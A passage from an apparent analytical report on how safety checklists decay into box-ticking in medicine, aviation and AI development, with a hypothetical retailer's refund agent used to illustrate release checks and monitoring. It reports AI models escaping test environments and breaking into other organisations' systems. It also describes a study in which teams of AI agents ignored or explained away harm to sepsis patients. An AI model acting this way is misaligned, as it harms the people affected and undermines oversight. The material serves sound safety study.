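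In Colorado, completion varied widely between checklist items, which the averages don't show. Teams confirmed the patient and the procedure in at least 95% of operations, but they discussed the expected blood loss in only 19% and the length of the operation in 16%, and they heard the anaesthetist's concerns in 39%. They did the reminder items that everybody recognises as important and skipped many of the items meant to start a conversation. Some of this may be harmless, since a team that removes gall bladders together every week has little reason to predict the blood loss aloud each time, and the observers didn't record how complex each operation was. Still, 4% of observers described a team as "just going through the motions", a problem that a completed form wouldn't show.

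For *A qualitative study comparing experiences of the surgical safety checklist in hospitals* (2013), Aveling, McCulloch and Dixon-Woods interviewed 39 staff and watched surgical teams for 112 hours at two hospitals in the UK and one in sub-Saharan Africa. The British teams read the checks aloud and filled in every form, but some people carried on chatting or preparing equipment. Staff often did the pre-anaesthetic checks after the patient was unconscious and could no longer confirm anything.

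At the African hospital, a nurse usually filled in the form alone, often without speaking to the team. One nurse ticked "specimen is correctly labelled" while the specimen was still inside the patient. The forms always recorded that someone had marked the surgical site, although the hospital had no surgical markers. They also recorded team introductions, which never took place.

The nurses had reasons other than laziness for doing this. They had no power to buy markers, or to cancel an operation when the hospital was short of machines for measuring blood oxygen, and some staff feared the legal consequences of an honest record. A tick was the only answer that let the operation go ahead without trouble. AI teams can face similar pressure. If the retailer requires six night and day drills but won't pay anyone to work the extra shifts, it pushes the head of support to record drills that never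 happened.

Aveling and colleagues also saw their presence change how often staff used the checklist. When they arrived at the African hospital, staff used it in few operations. By the last two days, staff were using it in all of them, but the forms were no more complete. An auditor who announces a visit may therefore see much more checklist use than usual and still learn little about whether staff do the checks properly.

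Completion rates can be high and still carry almost no information. Periop Leader, a trade publication for operating-room managers, describes a study of 591 operations in which staff completed about 96% of checklist items whether or not the operation ran into delays. Fidelity differed slightly, at 77.1% in operations with delays and 80.5% in the others, although a delay is a much less serious outcome than a death.

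### Airline crews and the Nimrod

Pilots had run into the same problems earlier. Degani and Wiener began their work after several crashes in the 1980s in which crews had misused their checklists. Normally, one pilot reads out an item and the other checks it and replies. Crews sometimes called out several items at once and got the replies together, or worked from memory. This saves a few seconds, but the second pilot no longer looks at each control before answering.

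A pilot can also give the right answer without looking properly. In August 1988, Delta Air Lines Flight 1141 crashed on takeoff from Dallas, killing 14 people, because the crew had not extended the flaps, the surfaces that give a wing extra lift at low speed. The cockpit recording includes the flaps item and the correct reply from the first officer, who had probably given it thousands of times, nearly always with the flaps in the right place.

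Madaio and colleagues report that aviation researchers came to see the checklist as only the "outer shell" of the problem, with an airline's procedures and culture underneath.

A safety case can also become box-ticking, even though it has to contain an argument. On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had finished the aircraft's safety case the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that it had become a paperwork exercise. The people preparing it assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for over 30 years, so they were documenting a conclusion they already held. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, yet the project went ahead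 as though the work was complete. The case also underestimated the hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft, fuel reaching a very hot air pipe.

A developer that has released ten models without a disaster could easily treat its eleventh safety case as a box-ticking exercise. OpenAI's training guidelines require a dissent report, which is a sensible defence provided the dissenter has time to examine the system as well as the safety case.

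### How it could happen at the retailer

Suppose the refund agent succeeds, and the retailer releases a new version every month. By the sixth release, several ticks no longer mean much, even though nobody decided to stop doing the checks.

Some staff tick items from memory instead of checking them. For example, a security manager who set up log masking in the spring might tick that item without searching the logs, unaware that a colleague has since turned the masking off to trace a fault and forgotten to turn it back on. Experienced people are probably the most prone to this, because their memory is usually right.

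The lead engineer starts each new checklist by copying the last one. This saves an afternoon and is reasonable for answers that can't have changed. But every box in the copy is already ticked, so the engineer has to spot outdated answers instead of checking each item again. If the new version has a tool for looking up gift orders, the old answer about the lookup tool may be wrong, and nothing on the form shows this. A team that has a language model draft the answers runs a similar risk, and because the wording is new each time, the answers will also look like new work. The retailer can reduce both risks by starting each release with the result and evidence fields blank.

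A third way to get a tick is to narrow the item until the system passes. For example, the new version might leak nine times in 60,000 test requests, well over the limit. Eight of the leaks involve couriers' notes. Somebody argues that the notes are a problem with the database, which another team looks after, and that it would be fairer to count only leaks the agent "causes". That leaves one leak in 60,000, and the agent passes. Each step sounds reasonable, but the agent still gives out customers' phone numbers as often as before.

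Reported compliance with surgical checklists also depends heavily on how compliance is defined. In *Compliance with the surgical safety checklist in Switzerland*, Fridrich, Imhof and Schwappach (2022) reported average compliance of 91%, using data on 8,622 operations from 12 hospitals. They counted a section of the checklist as used if staff had completed at least one item in it. When they excluded sections that hospitals had marked as only partly done, the average fell to 81%. Staff had used all three sections, at least in part, in 79% of operations. A manager who saw only the 91% figure would not know about these gaps, and Fridrich and colleagues warn that high compliance rates can create a false sense of safety.

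Completing the form can also become the goal, most likely when managers track it, as they might if the retailer's board gets a monthly chart of completed checklists. The head of support then has much more reason to care about the date on the drill record than about whether the night shift could stop the agent. If a drill goes badly, the quickest way to get the checklist completed is to repeat the drill with the best night worker. The record would be accurate, but it wouldn't show whether anyone could stop the agent on nights when that worker is off.

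Staff also miss checks when nobody is clearly responsible for them. ECRI (2014), a US patient-safety organisation, describes a children's hospital that expected surgeons to run the checklist but had never specified their role. The hospital clarified who did what and had staff adapt the list to their work, and use of the checklist rose from 30% to 96% of operations in two years. These figures alone can't show whether the teams were paying attention.

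### Small departures that become normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber rings meant to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets. Engineers had seen damage to such rings on earlier flights. The design allowed for no such damage, so the first case alarmed them. But the shuttle came back safely, and the engineers and managers worked out why the damage was tolerable. When they next found damage, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted.

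Vaughan found little rule-breaking. People held the required reviews and filled in the required documents, but their idea of an acceptable result had changed.

The same thing could happen to the retailer's drills. Staff have to switch the agent off within 15 minutes. At the second release, one night drill takes 17 minutes, and the director makes an exception, which seems reasonable. At the third release it takes 20, only three minutes longer than the time the director already accepted. By the seventh it takes 30. At full scale, the agent would handle about 1,040 requests in that time, twice as many as the retailer originally decided to risk, although no single meeting approved the increase.

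Uneventful releases make this worse, because people treat them as evidence that a slow switch-off is safe. A slow switch-off does harm only if the agent develops a serious fault. If that happens in one release out of 20, the retailer has a 60% chance of ten releases without trouble, however slow the night shift is. The reviewers should therefore compare each result with the original criterion, never with last month's exception. If they decide that 15 minutes was too strict, they can change the criterion openly, with a reason that would have been convincing before anyone saw the drill times.

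### Evidence from AI companies

Biffl and colleagues watched people in Colorado complete a checklist without telling them they were being observed. Nobody seems to have done this for AI releases, so the evidence there is more limited and less direct.

Balayn and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, studied software packages that measure whether a model treats groups of people differently. They asked 30 machine-learning practitioners to develop a model and describe how they went about it. The toolkits could prompt people to think about fairness, but they could also lead people to treat it as finished once they had computed the metrics, leaving aside harms that no metric in the package covered. A study of 30 people doing a set task can't show how common this is in companies, but it suggests that a convenient tool can cause box-ticking by defining the job too narrowly,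 even without a cynical manager or a deadline.

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024) analysed about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. A model card describes a model for people who might use it. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently and were much more likely to leave out the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact. The problem here is missing sections, and many of the developers were hobbyists with no duty to write anything. But the pattern resembles the one in Colorado, in that people complete the parts they know by heart and skip the parts that would make them think about what could go wrong.

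When Anthropic updated its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, it listed ways it had fallen short of the previous version during the policy's first year. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late. Staff had been unclear about how and where to record changes to the policy's provisional evaluations. Some evaluations had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk.

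The late evaluations are the easiest of these lapses to notice and probably the least important. The missing techniques matter more because an evaluation that doesn't bring out a model's full abilities can make a dangerous model look safe, and a checklist would still show the evaluation as complete and on time. Anthropic considered its models far enough below the thresholds for this not to matter, which may well have been true in 2024. The same shortcut would be much more serious with a model close to a threshold.

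The updated policy also lengthened the interval between scheduled evaluations from three months to six. A sceptic could call this normalisation of deviance, since the company missed a deadline and then relaxed it. It is also plausible that a tight schedule encourages rushed tests, and that fewer, more careful evaluations are better. Outsiders can at least argue about the change because Anthropic published the lapses and the new interval together, which they couldn't have done if staff had quietly backdated the results by three days.

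### Tests for box-ticking

The retailer can look for hollow ticks without accusing anybody. Several signs are visible in the records:

- An item has never failed. Either the hazard is well under control, or the check can't detect it.
- One person signed off several items within minutes. Six drills, two of them at night, can't all have happened on a Thursday afternoon.
- The evidence is older than the system. If the test log is from 3 March and the engineers built the current version on 9 March, the log is about a different agent.
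- The wording is identical to the last release's, including a typing error or the old version number.

None of these signs proves box-ticking. A careful engineer may do the checks over two weeks and sign them all on the same day, so the reviewer should look at the dates in the underlying logs before drawing a conclusion. It's worth having a program compare version numbers and dates and reject old evidence before the checklist reaches a reviewer.

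An item that never fails needs a closer look. The retailer would see thirty passes in a row if its lookup tool were excellent, but also if the test script reported "pass" whenever it crashed. To find out which is happening, an engineer can give the check something it should fail, by removing the lookup tool's access restriction in the test environment and running the usual 2,000 attempts. If the item still passes, the check is broken and the 30 earlier passes are not evidence that the restriction works.

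Repeating a few checks is the most direct test of whether people did them. After the owners have signed, someone else picks two of the five items and repeats them from the beginning. The choice has to be random, because people soon learn which items the reviewer likes to pick. If one item wasn't properly done, this has a 40% chance of finding it at any one release and a 78% chance over three. When a repeat gives a different result, the reviewer should first ask whether the system has changed since the original check.

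Planted faults test the people and the procedure together. The payments engineer might merge two invented customers' records in the test database, or switch off the masking in a copy of the logs, and then wait to see whether the owner of the item reports a failure. Catching one fault is weak evidence that the owner always does the check, but an owner who does it only half the time has about a 6% chance of catching four out of four, so a clean record over several months is stronger evidence. The retailer should tell staff that it plants faults, without saying when, and use what it finds to repair the procedure. It should also list every fault it plants and make their removal a blocking item on the release checklist, because a fault left in place could leak real addresses.

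A discussion can't be tested with a planted fault, but an observer could sit in, as in Colorado, and note who spoke and whether anyone raised a problem. The observer should preferably be someone who would normally be there, given what happened when outsiders visited the African hospital.

### How much carries over to AI

Surgeons and pilots use checklists far more often than AI developers do. Ontario's hospitals performed more than 100,000 procedures in three months, using nearly the same checklist each time. A frontier AI developer may release only a handful of major models in a year, each with a somewhat different set of tests. That is too few releases for it to ever learn from its own statistics whether the checklist prevents harm, especially if the harm is a rare catastrophe.

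Surgeons and pilots also know most of their hazards. Operating on the wrong leg is always a mistake, and a team can prevent it by checking the leg first. Madaio and colleagues argue that AI ethics is different because the risks are diffuse, people disagree about what words like "fairness" mean, and a simple technical action often can't guarantee a solution. They think structural engineering is the closer comparison, for reasons given earlier, but the evidence for checklists is weakest in that field. They note that little research has tested whether checklists work there, perhaps because buildings take so long and no two projects are the same, and that most of the existing research relies on simulations.

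The fall in surgical deaths is therefore not a good reason to expect a similar benefit from an AI release checklist. Even for surgery, the figure is in dispute.

The findings about how people fill in forms should transfer to AI much better. They come from hospitals on several continents and from airline cockpits, and the behavior they describe comes from haste, habit and a wish to avoid trouble, which are found in software companies too. If anything, AI developers may do worse than the Colorado surgical teams. Those teams were worst at the discussion items, and a frontier release depends more on discussion because so much of the danger is unfamiliar.

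AI teams have an advantage over a nurse who has to tick a box to show that the team paused, because a test program can automatically log the time, the model version and every result. For items checked this way, the retailer could drop the tick and have the release system read the log. Staff would then have more time for the items that need judgement. They would still have to make sure that the program tests the right thing, since a useless test can run for years without an error.

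## What makes people carry out the checks

Suppose the retailer's head of support has no overtime budget for the last two night drills before the refund agent's general release on Friday. They can run the drills anyway, ask for a delay, or record made-up times. Their choice will depend largely on what happened to the last person who asked for a delay.

Safety culture means the shared habits, incentives and expectations that decide how an organisation treats safety when it conflicts with other aims. A staff survey is a weak way to measure it, since nearly everyone will agree that safety matters. But some parts of it leave traces that a reviewer can check:

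| Part of the culture | What to look at | A worrying sign at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Time and staff for the checks | The hours the checks need and the hours in the release plan | The five items need 12 working days and the plan allows five |
| Power to stop a release | Who has used it, and what happened next | Three releases failed a blocking item and all three went ahead |
| Reward or penalty for raising a problem | What became of the last few people who raised one | The support worker who objected in spring is no longer on the project |
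| Leaders' conduct under deadline | Decisions in the last week before a launch | The director has cut tests short four times and never moved a launch date |
| A named person responsible | The owner's name, and whether that person can get a fault fixed | The owner left the company in June |

Penalties for speaking up can hide a fault that several people have noticed. If ten people work with the agent, each might have an even chance of noticing a particular fault. The retailer will then almost certainly hear about the fault if everyone who notices it reports it. If only one in ten of those who notice it would report it, the chance falls to about 40%.

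### Forty-eight practitioners in 2020

The fairness checklist study by Madaio and colleagues is still one of the most detailed accounts of what people who build AI systems expect from a checklist. It is indirect evidence about a frontier developer's safety checks because it concerns fairness and dates from April 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT.

The researchers began with 14 interviews of 60 to 90 minutes, asking how teams dealt with fairness problems and showing participants a surgical checklist as an example. Meanwhile, two of the researchers and others at their institution drafted a fairness checklist covering six stages, from the first idea for a system to its later changes. They took the draft to 27 workshops with 38 people. Participants stuck notes on items they would change and coloured dots on those that would be especially easy or hard. In the second round of workshops,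 they also responded to storyboards of a checklist working well or badly in a company. The 48 participants included 15 product or program managers, 13 data scientists or machine-learning engineers, and smaller numbers of designers, software engineers, researchers, consultants and content editors.

Few participants described any formal process for fairness. One data scientist said that an engineer would occasionally spot something that looked unfair, and the team would discuss it and find a fix. The work depended on individuals who cared about fairness and kept bringing it up, often against their own interests. "I get paid to go fast," said one participant, whose competitors released something every week. Another complained that there was no set point for objections, so raising a problem meant being "this annoying squeaky wheel". A third had watched senior staff give a room full of junior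 designers advice that is hard to follow, which was to do the ethical thing and not worry about their careers.

Participants thought a checklist that required somebody to ask who might be harmed could make the question easier to raise, because the person asking would be following a procedure and be less likely to look like a troublemaker. Several compared the checklist to the "big red button" in software security, which anyone may press. A checklist could also protect time for the work, because teams under pressure first drop whatever isn't an official process.

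They attached conditions to this. They wanted the items to come at moments when teams already pause, and to include worked examples, because many people were afraid of missing something and didn't know what to ask. They also wanted leaders to make fairness a priority and teams to be free to adapt the list. They feared that a checklist without these conditions would do harm by encouraging people to do the minimum or to treat a social problem as purely technical. One participant thought that product managers' incentives already pushed them to appear to have done the right thing.

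The participants didn't entirely agree about measurement. Some wanted leaders to include fairness in the metrics they use to judge teams, because otherwise the participants couldn't justify spending time on it. One imagined a vice president reviewing every product manager's green, yellow and red ratings each quarter. Ontario's hospitals show how easily such ratings could turn green without anything improving. But this participant imagined the vice president responding to a red rating by asking how to help, and a product manager who expects help rather than a reprimand has much less reason to hide a red rating.

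These findings are about what people believed. Madaio and colleagues planned to try the checklist with teams but had not yet done so. They recruited participants partly through social media and personal contacts, so people who already cared about fairness were probably more likely to take part. The study is good evidence that advocates felt exposed, but much weaker evidence that a checklist would have protected them.

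### When the launch date is fixed

Most of the recent evidence about frontier developers comes from journalists and former staff. It is biased towards failures, because journalists rarely report tests that finish on time. But it includes several cases in which a company already had a check and seems to have put meeting a deadline, or simply moving ahead, before carrying it out.

In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without approval from the safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described this to the journalist Kevin Roose in 2024. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4, but later confirmed that it had. The board could refuse a release only if somebody asked for its approval, so it relied on the people it was meant to restrain to come to it. The retailer could avoid this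 weakness by having its software block all customer requests to the agent until the operations director has entered an approval for that exact version.

Companies shorten tests more often than they skip them, and shortened tests are harder to judge. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week, and that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI attributed the shorter times to more efficient and automated testing.

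That may be partly true, since a program can finish in an hour what once took a person a week. But one of the GPT-4 testers told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. Automation speeds up tests that people have already designed, but it helps less when testers have to work out gradually what to look for. A company could support its case for shorter tests by showing that they still find the faults the longer ones found.

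The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees emailed senior executives about weak security around OpenAI's models. The executives told them that tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. Months later, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environments and attacked other organisations. The company says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

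It isn't clear that acting on the emails would have prevented the escapes. Executives at a large company receive many warnings, and people remember the ones that came true. But the executives reportedly responded by citing the schedule, when they could have said that they had looked into the warning and found the security adequate. Even if the warning was wrong, that response leads staff to expect the same answer next time.

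Budgets are easier to check than attitudes. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a "superalignment" team, which worked on keeping very capable AI under human control. The team received only about 1–2%, according to a New Yorker investigation that the newsletter Tech Brew summarised in 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the magazine that the company would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". A company may have good reasons to change a research budget, and this one was for research rather than release checks. But because the promise included a number, outsiders could see that OpenAI had delivered at most a tenth of it. The retailer's director could write down how many hours each release will get for its checks, then compare that with the hours staff spent.

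### What happens to people who object

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the researchers allege that OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers, while OpenAI says that all three broke clear policies on sensitive information more than once and that it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns.

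Some details are awkward for each side. Wang had opened an executive's email. She says she had earlier received access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported the mistake within minutes. Korbak was the technical contact for METR when it investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer. He says a manager told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no specifics and nothing in writing.

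In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni maintain that the company was still writing its policies on outside collaboration during the investigation. OpenAI calls the policies clear. Outsiders can't settle this without seeing them and their dates. But the effect on colleagues doesn't depend entirely on who is right. If staff can't tell whether the three broke a rule or annoyed an executive, the cautious response is to say less to everybody. The three therefore ask OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups. This seems a sensible request even if the dismissals were justified, and a company can grant it with little effort before an incident. The retailer, for example, could tell its support staff in one paragraph which recordings they may show, and to whom, when they report a fault.

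Some employees have spoken up despite fear. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for slower development of the most advanced AI. But signing with hundreds of colleagues is much safer than being the only person who objects to an imminent launch, and a release review usually needs someone willing to object alone.

The two best-known resignations of autumn 2026 were more about the direction of the whole industry than about any single check. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September after three years. Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that he warned people not to underestimate the technology's power, in posts that 100 million people saw. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic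 had no plan yet. It is unusual for a company's senior researcher to agree in public with somebody who has just resigned in protest. Hubinger's reply is some evidence that people at Anthropic can say alarming things and keep their jobs, but it doesn't show that saying them changes a release.

David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI is relevant to checklists because he had led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches. According to The News International's summary of his essay in The Atlantic, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), Robinson thinks the rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care, and he blames the culture more than any missing rule. In a passage that appears in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argues that OpenAI's practice of releasing models, looking for problems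 and then improving the safeguards "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures are growing as models become more capable. He wants AI labs to run more like nuclear plants. OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

Robinson's argument is strongest for failures that a company can't reverse, such as a model breaking into somebody else's systems. Robinson wrote 12 launch reports, and so knows better than almost anyone how much time went into them. But people who resign in protest are rarely typical employees, and Robinson's judgement that the culture is broken is hard to check without examples of tests that staff dropped or rushed.

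In the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published on 24 November, Mills (2026) draws on a larger but anonymous group of more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They say many employees no longer believe that the strongest internal models can be released safely. Some think the problem is fixable, and others would stop training new models. Several fear that executives will choose profits over safety, or think that executives have lost touch with how serious the risks are.

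OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to its stricter release requirements. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may hold back "even when it costs us". Both companies had recently delayed something, which gives these replies some support. Two dozen sources are too few to establish how common the fears are among thousands of staff, and people who talk to reporters are probably more worried than the rest. The article could mean that staff are arguing about whether to release a model, which a release review needs, or that they are telling a journalist because their managers won't listen, in which case the review has already lost much of its value. A company could find out which is closer to the truth by comparing the worries in its own review records with the ones in the press.

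### Teams in which everybody leaves it to somebody else

People can feel free to speak and still say nothing, because each assumes someone else will. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students heard over an intercom what sounded like a fellow participant having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear it too.

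AI agents can behave similarly when they work in teams, and companies increasingly use them to build, test and check software. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent working alone with a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. In the clearest experiment, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case of sepsis was fatal.

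The instructions conflicted. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 people, and even a perfect program would then cost an average of $1,445 a patient. The agents had to choose how far to favour safety over money.

Teams of agents usually made worse choices for patients than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models in the study, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and five points or less for the two weaker models. In another task, which involved a news recommender that could gain views by promoting misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A developer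 therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from the team's results on a different task.

Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the agents' transcripts to find out what had gone wrong. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it was missing sick patients. When they did discover the problem, they were less likely to try to fix it, and more often passed it on, explained it away or ignored it. Each coder was responsible for a module, and none was responsible for making sure the program caught dying patients. Developers often want agents to keep to their assigned tasks, and an agent that exceeds its instructions can do serious damage, but in a team this restraint meant that no agent looked after the whole program.

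Several obvious remedies didn't work reliably. The researchers had coders review one another's work, assigned dedicated reviewers, told the reviewers to concentrate on safety, set up a group chat, and told every coder that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. They got the best results when they named one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and had the project manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work.

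The table gives the average gain over the basic team in the share of sepsis cases caught. The last column shows how much of that gain remains after accounting for whether any agent tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Gain over the basic team (percentage points) | Gain that remains |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
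| Safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead helped mostly by getting the team to test and repair the program. The document hardly affected testing, and Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made each coder's decisions more cautious. This would explain why the two worked best together. A company that only circulates a safety policy may get somewhat more careful work but still have nobody who checks the finished product.

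The evidence is limited because all five models were Anthropic's, and the model that read the transcripts was another Claude model that had access to each run's outcome. On the news recommender, diffusion of responsibility explained the gap consistently only for Opus 4.7. The results partly extended to writing consulting proposals for clients with sometimes dubious aims, where an independent ethics lead raised a team of Opus 4.1 agents above the level of a single agent.

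The safety lead could edit everybody's files, which also conflicts with the usual advice to keep an agent's permissions to a minimum. A more restrained arrangement, in which coders had to report safety concerns to a project manager who could read the files but not edit them, didn't close the gap. If the retailer uses a team of agents to prepare its checklist, it could give one of them wide authority inside the test environment, where a bad edit does little harm, and no access to the live system. An agent can run 2,000 lookup attempts without tiring, but a human owner should still sign the item because the retailer can't hold an agent to account for skipping them.

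### Automated risk review at Meta

Companies can also automate the decision about whether a product needs human review. In May 2025, the journalists Bobby Allyn and Shannon Bond reported on internal documents describing Meta's plan to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments, which covered privacy and other possible harms from new features on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Previously, a feature generally couldn't launch until human reviewers had approved it. Under the new system, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle new and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions.

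There is a good case for automating some of these reviews. Reviewers who spend most of their week on changes to button colours will be tired and hurried when a dangerous feature arrives. A program also checks the fortieth questionnaire of the day as thoroughly as the first, and its decision doesn't depend on who will be annoyed by a refusal.

The main problem is that the product team, which wants to launch, supplies the answers. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, warned that past self-assessments of this kind had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. Most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts, and the company doesn't judge them mainly on privacy. A human reviewer can notice that an answer sounds evasive, ask a question that isn't on the form, or remember that the same team was wrong last time.

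Audits help only if they are large enough. If a company makes 900 automatic decisions and nine of them wrongly treat a risky feature as low-risk, an audit of a random 5% has only a 37% chance of including any of the nine. The company would do better to send certain answers straight to a person, such as any mention of children, health or a new use of old data, and to have someone outside the product team redo a sample of the questionnaires. The retailer could safely automate the approval of a change to the agent's greeting, but a new tool that opens customer records should always go to a person.

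### Whether a checklist can change a culture

Some people who design checklists think a checklist can improve an organization's culture, because it gives junior staff standing to object. Others think it works only where leaders already want to hear objections, and that elsewhere it produces paperwork.

The first view has some support from medicine. Madaio and colleagues cite research in which nurses felt more able to raise safety concerns after their hospitals introduced surgical checklists, and surgeons were more likely to listen to them. They also interviewed a participant whose company had introduced accessibility checks, which make sure that disabled people can use a product. The participant said that teams didn't delay launches over accessibility problems at first, but later they "definitely" did, even if only one person had asked for the review, because the list made the requirement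 clear.

This mechanism is plausible, but the company's leaders had also made accessibility a priority, so the list may be only part of the reason. Another participant's story also suggests that leadership support matters. A chief technology officer told staff that they needed to think about ethics, and the participant described the effect as magic. The participant could then write and circulate a list of questions, but could not make a thousand people use it and had to hope that the leadership would.

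The aviation researchers' "outer shell" and the nurse who ticked boxes alone in an African operating room support the second view better than anything from AI companies does, because observers saw how staff used the lists. The AI cases also support it, but less certainly. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board, but the India test went ahead without it. OpenAI had testers and a safety team, but according to The New York Times, its executives put the release date first. It isn't obvious that another checklist item would have helped in either case.

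The second view seems right about the worst cases but too pessimistic about ordinary ones. If a director punishes people who delay a launch, no form will protect them for long. But many managers are neither hostile to safety nor especially interested in it, and many participants in the 2020 study wanted to do the right thing but had no official moment to do it. In a company like that, a checklist can make it normal to raise a problem and slightly embarrassing for a manager to dismiss one without giving a reason.

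A large company could test this fairly easily by giving half of its teams, chosen at random, a checklist that requires the most junior member to name one worry before each release, while the other half carried on as usual. After a year, it could count how many worries each group had recorded, how many had led to a change, and whether the people who raised them were still on their teams. If the first group recorded many more worries but changed no more products, the company would know that its staff were speaking up but its managers were failing to act.

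## Monitoring and response after release

The refund agent leaked once in 60,000 test requests, so the retailer releases it. Suppose that with real customers it leaks once in 5,000 requests, twice the limit. At that rate, it should have leaked about 12 times in testing, so the test requests can't have been much like real ones. Perhaps the engineers wrote too few records with couriers' notes. Nobody could tell this from the completed checklist, so the retailer will find out only by monitoring the agent after release.

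Before release, the retailer chooses what to watch and which observations will require it to act. It then gives the agent a small share of requests. If something goes wrong, staff limit the damage, find the cause, tell the people affected and reopen the checklist items that the failure proved wrong. They then return the repaired agent to a small share of requests and repeat the process.

### What to watch and when to act

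A trigger is an observation, agreed in advance, that obliges the organisation to act. The retailer should agree on its triggers before launch because afterwards everybody has a reason to explain a bad number away. Its list might look like this:

| What the retailer watches | Trigger | Who acts | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that contain another customer's details | Three confirmed leaks in a week at 10% of traffic | Lead engineer | Return the agent to 1% of traffic and investigate |
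| Records that the lookup tool opens | One record that doesn't belong to the logged-in customer | Head of customer data | Switch the agent off |
| Money refunded | An hourly total twice the usual one for that hour | Head of support | Turn off the refund tool and pass refunds to staff |
| Complaints | Two about the same fault in a day | Head of support | Find the recordings the same day |
| The monitor itself | It misses three planted leaks in a row | Engineer on call | Send requests to staff until the monitor works |

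A single wrong record is enough reason to switch the agent off, because the checklist item on the lookup tool allows none. The last row is easy to forget, but it matters because a crashed monitor reports no leaks, just like a working monitor that has found none. To check that the monitor still works, the engineers can have a program send it a made-up leak every few minutes, in a conversation that no customer sees.

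Counting near misses also helps. Suppose the refund agent retrieves a neighbour's details in 20 conversations for every one in which it passes them on. It then has a near miss about once in 250 requests. At 500 requests a day, a monitor that reads the whole trajectory should find about two on the first day, while the retailer might wait weeks for an actual leak.

### From 1% of traffic to all of it

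In a staged release, the organisation starts with a small share of use and widens it only if monitoring finds no serious fault. At 1% of traffic, the retailer's agent handles 3,500 requests a week. If it leaks in 1 of every 5,000 requests on average, the formula used for the tests gives about a 50% chance of at least one leak that week.

| Share of traffic | Requests in a week | Average leaks in a week | Chance of at least one leak | The same chance for an agent that leaks once in 60,000 |
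|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3,500 | 0.7 | 50% | 6% |
| 10% | 35,000 | 7 | Above 99% | 44% |
| 100% | 350,000 | 70 | Almost 100% | Above 99% |

A week without leaks at 1% is therefore weak evidence that there is no rare fault. If the retailer went straight from 1% to full scale, it would have an even chance of missing the fault and then leaking about ten times a day. A week at 10% would almost certainly expose the fault and would cause about seven leaks, compared with about 70 in a week at full scale. Those seven leaks would still affect real customers, which is a reason to test properly before release.

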